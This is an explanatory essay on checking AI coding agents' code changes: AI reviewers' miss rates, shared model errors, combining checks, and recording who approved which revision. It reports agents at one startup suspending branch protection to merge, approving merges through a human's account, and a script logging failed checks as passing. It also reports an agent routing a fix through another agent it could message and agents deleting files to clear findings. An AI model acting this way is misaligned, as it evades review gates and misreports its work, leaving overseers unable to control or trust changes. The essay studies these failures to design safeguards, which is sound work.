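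A team can find more flaws if it is willing to read more review comments. With Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's security review software found 81.5% of the flaws, while an ordinary review found 73.8%. The software also produced 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5, at about ten times the typical cost. But OpenAI's security plugin lowered the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found by 8.3 percentage points compared with an ordinary review, mostly because reviews with the plugin more often reported nothing.

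### Why few wrong findings don't mean few misses

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's AI reviewer flags issues in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. Engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. These figures cover only the issues it flags, so they don't measure how many faults it misses.

Suppose the reviewer makes 750 findings on 100 large changes, and engineers mark 5 as incorrect. The reviewer has missed about 55 faults if the changes contain 800 real ones, and more than 2,200 if they contain 3,000. Anthropic's two percentages would be the same in both cases. The share marked incorrect may understate the false alarms, because engineers can ignore a doubtful finding without marking it.

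This gap between useful comments and faults found also occurs in practice. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known faults.

A team can estimate how often its reviewer misses bugs by running it on old changes that later caused bugs, without telling it that a bug exists. The team should also include changes that caused no trouble, to see how often the reviewer objects to them.

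Anthropic reports that the tool raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%. Anthropic still leaves approval to a person.

### What human reviewers find

Formal code inspection began at IBM, where Michael Fagan described it in 1976 as a process with separate stages for preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarises later studies of the lighter reviews most teams now use. At Microsoft, review comments were mostly about style, small improvements and the author's intentions. Another Microsoft paper is titled "Code reviews do not find bugs", where "bugs" means deep errors of logic. But research cited by Yang, He and colleagues links wider participation in review to fewer faults after release.

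Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged, so an AI reviewer that disagrees with one person is not necessarily wrong.

In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, people did relatively better on problems that would make the code hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers did better on severe bugs and reliability faults. So a second review by a person can still be useful even when the AI reviewer finds more bugs overall.

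Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes made by people and changes made by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if doubts remain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Accepts own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
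| Would pause the review over unclear ownership | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers show what people believe they do, and the experiments that Rahman and colleagues summarise had mixed results. In an experiment with 28 students, those who knew that a model had written the code put more effort into checking it and did better. In a larger one, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no measurable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A team may therefore gain more from keeping changes simple than from labelling them as AI-written.

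Reading an AI review first may also narrow what a person looks for. In a controlled study cited by Yang, He and colleagues, expert developers who were given AI-generated reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. On a high-risk change, the human reviewer should therefore read the code before the AI reviewer's comments.

### Mistakes that models share

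Letting one agent review another works best if they have different blind spots, but several studies suggest that agents often share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues, a study by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

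More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

The security study by Yang, Yang and colleagues found that models also share misses in code review, where, unlike in a multiple-choice test, a reviewer can miss a fault without giving a wrong answer. All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws, when fewer than one would be expected if their misses were independent. Three of the leading models together found 238 flaws, and adding the other five raised the total only to 242.

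It isn't clear why all eight models missed the 23 flaws. Those flaws may be harder to find, the scoring may have been too strict, or the models may have learned from similar data. Anthropic's security review software, using one of the eight models, found six of the 22 flaws it finished reviewing. A current model can therefore find at least those six, though each report that identified one contained 14 to 32 findings. When reviewers keep missing the same flaws, a different procedure may help more than another model.

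A second model can still be useful. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the author's model found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised that to 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. A small model from another company did no better than the author's own model.

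*Viva La Vida* (2026) reports a stricter test from mathematics, in which a Gemini model approved 3 of 12 failed attempts to prove an open problem, calling one "mathematically rigorous". A GPT model rejected all three. Using models from different companies therefore catches some mistakes, but as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, this doesn't establish that the models' errors are independent. A team has to measure how independent they are on its own changes.

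Models can also judge related models too kindly. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers and found that they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge that believes the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. This favouritism isn't always present, though. In the security study, Claude Opus 5.5 graded reviews that included its own, and its score for itself differed by one flaw out of 265 from the score given by Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model. It was instructed to write specific criteria for each flaw before assessing the findings, which may have helped.

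### The dispute over ending human review

Monperrus argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. The argument has three parts:

- **Agents can do the job.** Teams review code to find faults, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes. Monperrus argues that agents can serve each purpose at lower cost.
- **Human review of agents' code gives false assurance.** Subtle errors are hard to see in hundreds of lines of plausible code, so people approve because it looks right and the tests pass.
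- **People can't keep up.** Developers at large companies already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and agents keep producing more code.

Monperrus's proposal is more moderate than his title suggests. An independent agent would review each change, and people would step in when the agent's confidence was low or the risk was high. People would also keep control of new architecture and of code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. This is close to what Vercel and Meta already do. The main disagreement is over ordinary features and bug fixes, which Monperrus would leave to agents.

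The second part of the argument is well supported. At Vercel, for example, most voluntary reviews of low-risk changes produced no comments. The first part is weaker, because Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies heavily on benchmarks that measure how well agents write fixes. More recent tests of AI reviewers support his case, since the best reviewers find many bugs that people missed. But his main safeguard against missed faults is agreement among several independent agents, and the 23 flaws that eight models missed show that this safeguard is limited.

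One objection to AI review is that an AI reviewer can't be held responsible. If a change harms customers, someone has to explain the decision and repair the damage. Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, not in review. He also points out that companies can govern AI review like any other automated check. A manager can take responsibility for such a system without reading every change, but someone still has to be able to fix the code when it fails.

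A second objection is that many developers learn code by reviewing it. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review and found a recurring worry about "comprehension debt", in which developers who stop reading changes closely understand less of their own software and become worse at reviewing and repairing it. Monperrus answers that agents can explain code on demand, though he accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and need other ways to teach each other. Agarwal and colleagues present their account as a theory to test. If it is right, it also counts against quick human approvals, because they teach the reviewer almost nothing.

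The third objection is that an agent may not know what the change is for. Monperrus would keep human review where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen, but a team often can't tell in advance which changes those are. The shop's code doesn't show that the accountant needs gift-card sales in the monthly total, so the fix looks like a routine one that an agent could approve. Someone who knows how the staff use the export could supply that fact when reviewing the patch, or add it to the acceptance criteria the evening before. Adding it to the criteria takes less time and lets the agent use it while working.

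## Combining the checks into one decision

A change may pass its tests but leave an unexplained difference in a database and draw two objections from a reviewer. The team needs a rule, written in advance, for combining these results into one decision, because no single check is enough. *The Verification Horizon* points out that tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to game, but cover only a small part of what the developer wants. Model judges cover more, though a strong agent can exploit their weaknesses, and human experts can't review everything.

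### Veto, score or referral

A team can combine its checks in three simple ways:

- Under a veto rule, the change goes in only if every check passes.
- Under a weighted score, each passed check earns points, and the change goes in if the total reaches a threshold.
- Under a referral rule, the checks decide when they all agree, and a person decides when they don't.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty. The team uses tests, a side-effect check and an AI review. Each misses 40% of the faulty changes and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones, and their errors are unrelated. The score weights the three equally and accepts any change that passes at least two. The person misses 10% of the faulty changes and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones.

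| Rule | Faulty changes accepted, of 100 | Good changes refused, of 900 | Changes a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 6 | 128 | 0 |
| Score, two passes out of three | 35 | 7 | 0 |
| Referral | 14 | 7 | 200 |

The veto rule lets in the fewest faults but rejects one good change in seven. Every extra veto raises that share, and with eight such checks the team would reject a third of its good changes.

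Referral saves most of those changes, but it is worthwhile only if the reviewer is careful. A reviewer who missed 40% of faults, as the checks do, would read 200 changes and still let the number of faulty changes accepted rise to 35, the same as under the score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that the person in such a workflow may see too little, arrive too late or have no authority to stop the change. Referral also doesn't catch the six faulty changes that pass all three checks, because those never go to a person.

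In a score, good results can cancel out a serious bad one. The invoice patch that showed customers each other's invoices passed six of the eight checks in the earlier table, so it would score 75% with equal weights.

Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, works out exactly when a weighted score can accept a change that failed a check. Suppose tests have a weight of 0.4, and the side-effect check and the review 0.3 each. A change that fails only the review scores 0.7, so it is accepted at any threshold of 0.7 or less. With a threshold above 0.7, any failed check blocks the change, just as it would under a veto rule.

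Besanson recommends scores for choosing between options that are already acceptable. For example, a system in *R2E-Gym* (2025) picks the best of several patches for the same task. The system levelled off at about 42% to 43% of tasks solved when it used only tests or only a model's judgement, but reached 51% when it combined them.

### A rule for overnight changes

The most practical rule is to let checks with definite answers block a merge and to send doubtful results to a person. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts checks by whether they protect the result, the method or the packaging, and a team can use that distinction to decide which checks should block a merge. A wrong total in the shop's export should always block it, but a badly formatted pull request title needn't.

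The reviewer's answer also needs a form that the rule can use. In *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark built on changes to a mathematics library, AI reviewers answer "merge ready", "not merge ready" or "uncertain". They also list the problems that block the merge and the smallest changes that would fix them. With answers like these, the shop's rule could be:

1. A skipped, missing or unfinished check counts as a failure.
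2. A failed test or an edit to a forbidden file sends the change back to the agent.
3. A review finding that comes with a failing test also sends it back.
4. An unexplained side effect, a finding without proof or an "uncertain" verdict goes to a person, along with the evidence for and against.
5. A change in the high risk class goes to a person even if every check passes.
6. The change merges only when all the results belong to the same revision.

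The agent shouldn't be able to keep requesting reviews of the same code until one approves it. If each review has an independent 40% chance of missing a fault, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three will approve the faulty change. A rejection should therefore stand until the code changes or a person finds that the rejection was wrong. The same rule should apply to a failure from a test that fails only some of the time.

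### Cheap and certain checks first

As long as no check alters the code, the order of the checks doesn't affect the result of a veto rule, but it does affect the cost. Suppose a test run costs $0.10, an AI review costs $2, and each rejects 105 of 1,000 changes. Running the tests first costs $1,890, because 105 changes never reach the reviewer. Running the review first costs about $2,090.

That saves only a tenth. A better reason to run the tests before the review is that the agent will edit the code after a failed test, which wastes any review of the earlier version. A sensible order is to compare file and package lists, build the code, run the tests, compare the old and new versions, and then start the review, with a person reviewing last.

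According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a model can judge a patch without the setup needed to run it, but its verdict is less reliable and may depend on style. A quick AI reading can therefore catch obvious problems early, but it shouldn't replace the later review.

When the agent fixes a problem that the reviewer found, all the checks have to run again. Besanson calls an earlier judgement stale once something it relied on has changed. A team rarely knows exactly which checks depend on which code, so repeating them all, including the review, is safer than trying to rerun only the affected ones.

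The fix may even remove the feature. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted faults in 25 pull requests and gave agents the findings of a checker that Wynter's company sells. In 29 of 125 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cleared a finding by deleting a file that the pull request had added. It did this in only 2 runs when the checker also reported deleted files. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed the fault and kept the files in 107 runs, but in 21 of those the code didn't compile or had lost the feature. The agents couldn't compile code, so agents that can run a build should do better.

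Automatic corrections, such as a formatter or a tool that removes unused packages, should run before the checks and always in the same order. Besanson simulated two automatic corrections to a purchasing decision and found that reversing their order changed the result in 86 of 243 cases.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose the shop already runs tests and wants to add an AI reviewer, with either check able to reject a change. As before, assume for illustration that 10% of changes are faulty, and that each check misses 40% of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

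With tests alone, 40 of the 100 faulty changes and 855 of the 900 good ones are accepted, so 40 of the 895 accepted changes (4.5%) are faulty.

The reviewer helps only with the 40 faults that the tests missed. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the tests' misses, the reviewer also misses 40% of those, which leaves 16. But some faults are hard for both checks, so the reviewer may miss more. The share of faults that both miss is

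m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

m1 and m2 are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0 means a miss by one check gives no information about whether the other will miss the same fault. When the miss rates are equal, a correlation of 1 means both checks miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28, so both checks miss 28 of the 100 faults.

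The reviewer also refuses 5% of the 855 good changes that passed the tests, which leaves 812.

| Checks | Faulty changes accepted | Good changes accepted | Faulty share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Tests and reviewer, independent misses | 16 | 812 | 1.9% |
| Tests and reviewer, correlation 0.5 | 28 | 812 | 3.3% |
| Tests and reviewer, identical misses | 40 | 812 | 4.7% |

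If the misses are identical, adding the reviewer makes the result slightly worse, because the reviewer removes only good changes.

When one check misses far fewer faults than the other, their misses can't be identical, so the correlation between them can't reach 1. For miss rates of 10% and 40%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.41. At that correlation, the weaker check catches none of the faults the stronger one misses, so 10% of faults still get past both.

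*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured these correlations on commands and other actions that agents might take, including 560 that a safeguard should have blocked. The median correlation was 0.43 between two AI judges and 0.01 between a set of fixed rules and a judge. In the shop's example, 3.1% of accepted changes would be faulty at the first correlation and 2.0% at the second. Results for code changes may differ, but the study supports combining different kinds of check, as does the finding that eight AI reviewers missed the same 23 security flaws.

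A check whose misses are independent of the other checks' misses can still be weak. The fixed rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked in areas they didn't cover. Making a check more accurate doesn't always help either. Yang tried an extra set of rules that cut the fixed rules' misses by a fifth, but the extra rules caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A team should therefore evaluate a new check by the faults it finds that the existing checks miss.

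### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority's answer. The method works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this assumed independence.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked independently, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.

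Twenty-three of the programs were each right more than 99.9% of the time. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been unrelated, but this happened 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests may remove individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings. They don't blame the specification, which had been tested in earlier use.

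They tested only one problem, and they conclude that the method may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability needed for software that lives depend on.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found the same pattern. They tested 48 programs written by five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Using a different agent or language often didn't prevent the shared failures.

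Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Part of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused over half of all failures. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs because most of their members shared a mistake.

### Estimating what the checks miss

A team needs estimates of its own miss rates before it can use the formula. It can get these estimates by planting known faults, replaying past incidents or comparing two reviewers' findings.

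Planting faults extends mutation testing to the other checks. The team adds known mistakes to copies of ordinary changes, on branches that can't be merged, and counts how many each check finds. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20, the estimated miss rate is 40%, though with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 61%.

The same trial can show how far two checks' misses overlap. Suppose the team plants 50 faults. The tests miss 20 and the reviewer misses 20, and 14 of those faults are the same. If the misses were independent, they would have only about 8 in common. The joint miss rate is 28%, which matches a correlation of 0.5 in the formula.

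Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, a criticism that Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) attribute to Musa and colleagues in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Planted faults may therefore make a check look better than it is. To make them more realistic, a team can copy faults that have escaped before.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, ran OpenAI's Codex on changes that had contributed to past incidents. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), the engineers responsible judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in about 22% of the incidents.

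All those changes had already passed code review, so the 22% is an estimate of the share of the existing reviewers' misses that a second reviewer would catch. That is more useful for this decision than the second reviewer's overall success rate. But the sample was small, with just over ten successes, and the engineers knew what had gone wrong when they judged the comments. OpenAI also published the result to promote its own product. And replays leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

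### Estimating unfound faults from two reviewers

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A team can do the same with two reviewers who work separately:

1. One reviewer finds 12 faults in a change and the other finds 10. They have 8 in common, so together they have found 14 different faults.
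2. Of the second reviewer's 10 faults, the first also found 8. This suggests that the first reviewer finds about 80% of all the faults.
3. If 12 faults are 80% of the total, the total is 15. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, here 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15.
4. Since the reviewers found 14, about 1 remains unfound.

The formula doesn't work when the reviewers' findings don't overlap, because it divides by zero. Chapman's version, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies to a different counting problem, avoids this by adding 1 to each count and subtracting 1 at the end. Here it gives 13 × 11 ÷ 9 − 1, or about 14.9, which is almost the same as the original formula's estimate.

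The estimate is too low if the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose the change has 25 faults. Fifteen are visible in the code, and the other ten depend on how the accountant uses the export, which neither reviewer knows. The reviewers could still find 12 and 10 of the visible faults, with 8 in common. The formula would again give an estimate of 1 remaining fault, but 11 would remain.

This error also appears with human reviewers. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on NASA staff's reviews of documents with known faults. With fewer than four reviewers, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. With four or five, the best versions typically missed the true total by 5% to 16%. El Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using two reviewers in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (2001). In their simulations, using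 an estimate to decide whether to review again worked better than never reviewing again.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks only for security holes and the other only for wrong totals, their findings will overlap little even if together they find nearly everything. False findings also raise the estimate, so someone should remove them before counting. If two similar reviewers produce a high estimate, that is a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate from them doesn't justify stopping.

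### Which check catches which fault

*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, concludes that running code, scanning it, asking a model and asking a person reveal different things and aren't interchangeable. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), which kept only faults that were hard to detect, even improved test suites caught at most about 30% of them.

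Scanners and linters miss different kinds of fault. Nine free tools together found only 8 of the 31 faults Wynter planted, many of which broke project-specific rules. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) compared standard security scanners with design review on five pieces of work and found no overlap in the kinds of fault they covered. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), type checkers, which look for mismatched kinds of data, found 2 of 29 faults in one category.

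The table is a guide to where each check is strongest, since any of them can miss a fault of its own kind.

| Fault | Checks most likely to catch it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result on an expected input | Ordinary tests | Security scanner, file list |
| Wrong result on an input nobody thought of | Property-based tests, a reviewer who runs the code | Ordinary tests |
| Weakened test or special-casing | Restored tests, hidden checks, a judge that looks for cheating | The agent's own test run |
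| Edit unrelated to the task | List of allowed files, a judge that checks scope | Tests |
| Damage to another feature that uses the same code | Old and new versions run on recorded traffic | Tests of the changed feature alone |
| Slower page or export | Repeated timings, count of database queries | Tests that check only the result |
| Common security hole or unsafe package | Security scanner, package check | Ordinary tests |
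| One customer's data shown to another | Tests with two customers, a reviewer who traces the data | General security scanner, tests with one customer |
| Deleted data or an unwanted message | Comparison of outside systems before and after, log of actions | Any check that reads only the diff |
| Duplicated code or a broken project rule | A reviewer who searches the repository, custom linter rules | Tests, general scanners |
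| Feature deleted to clear a finding | Rerun of the tests, check for deleted files | The check that reported the finding |
| Misunderstood request | A reviewer who starts from the criteria, a person who knows the purpose | Tests written by the same agent |

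## Recording who approved which version of the change

The shop's rule for overnight changes allows a merge only when all the results, including the approval, belong to the same revision. Suppose a colleague approves the gift-card fix at 8:40. At 8:50 the agent adds a commit that tidies the address function, and at 8:55 a script merges the branch. The pull request has an approval, but the colleague never saw the version that was merged.

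An approval has to name the exact revision that will be merged, and it has to come before the merge. A colleague who reads the code an hour after its release may still find a fault, but customers will already have been using the faulty code for an hour. The approval also has to come from someone other than the author, because the review is meant to test the author's belief that the change is right.

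GitHub can dismiss an approval automatically when a new commit arrives. At Bashi AI, a London startup, it dismissed 106 approvals in under three weeks, on a quarter of the pull requests. In 29 cases the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the shared version. One engineer told Manji that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". That is fine if the diff is unchanged, but in 26 cases the branch had gained other new commits. CI can compare the approved diff with the current one and show the reviewer what has changed.

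### How Bashi AI checked its own merges

Bashi AI builds credit-analysis software for funds that lend money. Prospective clients asked how it protects their confidential documents, so the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant would examine its controls. It planned to show the auditor that someone other than the author had approved every change. But its technical lead, Manji, was running many Claude Code sessions at once, and these opened, approved and merged pull requests through Manji's own GitHub account.

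The October 2026 study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October. Agents were involved in about 657 of them (84%). This count includes 428 that had no agent marker but came from the lead's account, through which agents opened almost everything.

To find out which approvals agents had submitted, Manji searched about 2,200 saved session transcripts for commands that approve or merge a pull request. Manji then paired each command with the GitHub event that followed it within ten minutes, or within four hours if the command was in a script that waits for checks. A hand check of 30 random pairs found one mistake. A pair shows that an agent issued the command, but not who decided to approve or merge the change.

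A separate algorithm uses GitHub's records to work out whether each merge met the conditions for approval and testing:

1. Find the time of the merge and the head, which is the last commit in the pull request.
2. Keep the approvals that accounts other than the author's gave before the merge. Ignore any that GitHub dismissed or that the same reviewer later replaced with another verdict.
3. Look for an approval that names the head. If there isn't one, the merge fails.
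4. Collect every run of the required check on the head that started before the merge, including repeat runs. If there are none, the merge fails.
5. Take the run that started last. The merge passes only if that run succeeded and finished before the merge.

The algorithm can find merges made while someone had switched off GitHub's rules, because it doesn't depend on GitHub having enforced them. Checking all 786 pull requests takes about a thousand requests to GitHub, which is few enough to repeat on a schedule.

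The approval and the check can both match the branch's head commit even if the branch is out of date with the shared version. Suppose the shop's fix works alone but breaks when combined with a new price format that another developer merged that morning. Nobody has tested the two together. A merge queue solves this by testing the merged result before it goes into the shared version.

### Who decided on 71 of the merges

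The company tightened its gate in stages. The table leaves out 63 package updates by a bot.

| Period in 2026 | Merges | Valid approval | Valid check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced from 3 October, into the shared version | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced from 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

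From 3 October, every merge into the shared version met both conditions. But for 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from the lead's account, and an agent had submitted it. In 57 of those, the change also carried an agent's marker, which means an agent had worked on the code and an agent had approved it, although GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work.

For some of these 71 changes, the agent passed on the lead's decision, and for others the lead had left the decision to the agent. Nobody noted which was which, and nobody can reconstruct it now. Manji doesn't conclude from this that the changes were made without anyone deciding on them.

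The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but that doesn't prove a person read the code closely. One of the two engineers had review agents read the diff and draft the review, then checked their findings and made the decision.

### How changes got around the gate

During the transition period, agents repeatedly suspended the gate. One script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. During an emergency security repair, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and put it back afterwards. Seventeen changes reached the protected branches without prior approval, of which 13 were approved later and four never were. Agents made every change to the gate's settings in the transcripts, because the account they used for approvals could also change the settings.

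On 1 October, a script merged four changes and logged them all as passing, although three had failed the required check and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. After a rerun of a failed job, the script had read the pull request's overall status instead of the required check on the head commit. Enforcement was off that day, so nothing else could block the merges.

On 14 October, an agent merged pull requests into branches that the gate didn't cover. Agents had split a redesign into eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below, and an engineer had approved all eight. The agent merged the top seven in 58 seconds, from the top down. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so six of the approvals were for outdated revisions by the time the agent used them. The checks on those six pull requests started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges.

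All six checks passed, and the engineer approved the combined 1,325-line change before it joined the shared version. The merges broke no company rule, since the gate was meant to protect only the shared version and the release branch. But GitHub's history records all seven merges under the technical lead's name.

The study covers one company with a three-person engineering team, and its enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji ran the agents, chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers who answered the survey. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The figure of 263 is fairly reliable because it comes from GitHub's records. The figure of 71 also relies on transcripts from the lead's machine, so it leaves out any approvals that agents submitted through the engineers' accounts. Any team whose agents use a developer's login could have the same gap in its records.

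### Separate identities and limited permissions

Written instructions did little to prevent these problems. Of 45 standing corrections that the company wrote for its agents, only 3 had a technical mechanism fully behind them. Manji recommends giving each agent role its own identity and limiting what that identity can do. For the shop, the permissions could look like this:

| Action | Writing agent | Reviewing agent | Merge script | People |
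|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push commits and open pull requests | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Comment on a change | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give an approval that counts | No | Only for low-risk changes, if the team allows it | No | Yes |
| Merge a change that has passed the gate | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the gate's settings | No | No | No | Administrators |

Giving an agent a separate account doesn't stop it from approving changes, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. Manji therefore suggests listing only people in the CODEOWNERS file and requiring an owner's approval. Agents can still submit reviews, but these don't count as an owner's approval. A team that lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes can limit this requirement to files where a person must decide.

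The agent must also have no access to a person's login. If it runs on a laptop where the developer is signed in to GitHub, it may be able to approve changes in the developer's name, even if it has its own account. For the same reason, the agent's own report that the developer agreed is not independent evidence.

Merge scripts should read the named check on the head commit, never an overall status. Bashi AI made this change after the false passes. It is the only item on the study's eight-point checklist that the company had in place during the study, and agents were still using the lead's account three days after the study period ended. The other seven items are untested proposals based on how the failures happened.

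GitHub's records also need some additions. The table is adapted from a list by Manji.

| Question | In GitHub's records | What the team should add |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | Account, verdict and time | Who decided, and which agent session submitted the approval |
| Did they approve the merged version? | The approved revision and the head | Approval of the combined revision, if several pull requests went into it |
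| Did the tests pass first? | The check's revision, times and result | Which tests the check included at the time |
| Did anything bypass the gate? | Current settings only | Every change to the settings, with its time, reason and author |
| Who merged it? | Account and time | The script or session, and the instruction it followed |

### An agent that asked another agent to push its fix

Permissions can look safe for each agent and still allow too much when agents work together. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes an agent that investigates incidents at Anthropic. It could read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it couldn't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it decided on its own to message another Claude agent that could write code and ask it to push the fix. A human review gate caught this.

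Permission to post messages had become an indirect way to change code, because an agent's access includes every other agent it can contact. Clinton concludes that a team should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on instructions or on beliefs about what a model can do.

Anthropic hasn't banned messages in which an agent without permission to make a change asks another agent to make it, and agents there now routinely talk to each other on Slack. The company gives each agent an identity for a single purpose and logs every automated approval, tool call and message between agents. Without the messages, the record of a change might show only the agent that made it, and a reviewer wouldn't know that the request came from an agent without permission.

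### What outside rules require

Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, give approvals that count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit dismisses Copilot's approval.

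According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review. An agent could therefore change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request, much as it could change the CI settings that test its work. Administrators should leave the instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve, so that a person has to approve any change to them.

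Under SOC 2's change-management criterion, CC8.1, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but SOC 2 doesn't require a second person to approve them. The current criteria date from 2017, and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) revised the accompanying guidance, called points of focus, in 2022.

Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* summarises part of that guidance as separating duties so that no one can approve or test their own work. But Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says a company need not address every point of focus. The company and its auditor decide whether its controls materially meet the criteria. An AI reviewer could therefore be acceptable, though the auditor would have to judge whether a second session of the model that wrote the code counts as a separate reviewer.

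The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with points of focus on AI governance, prompt manipulation and automated decisions. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and that the new version would apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) covers a related proposal on how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports. Bashi AI plans to disclose its agent-submitted approvals in its own system description.

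SLSA, a security standard for the software supply chain, is much stricter about who may approve. At Level 4, the highest source-code level in SLSA version 1.2, two "trusted persons" must agree to the final revision of every change to a protected branch. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation authorises to propose and approve changes. Their approval applies only to a specific context, such as one branch. If a team suspends a control, it can claim that control again only from a later revision. Bashi AI's ten-second suspension would therefore have interrupted any such claim.

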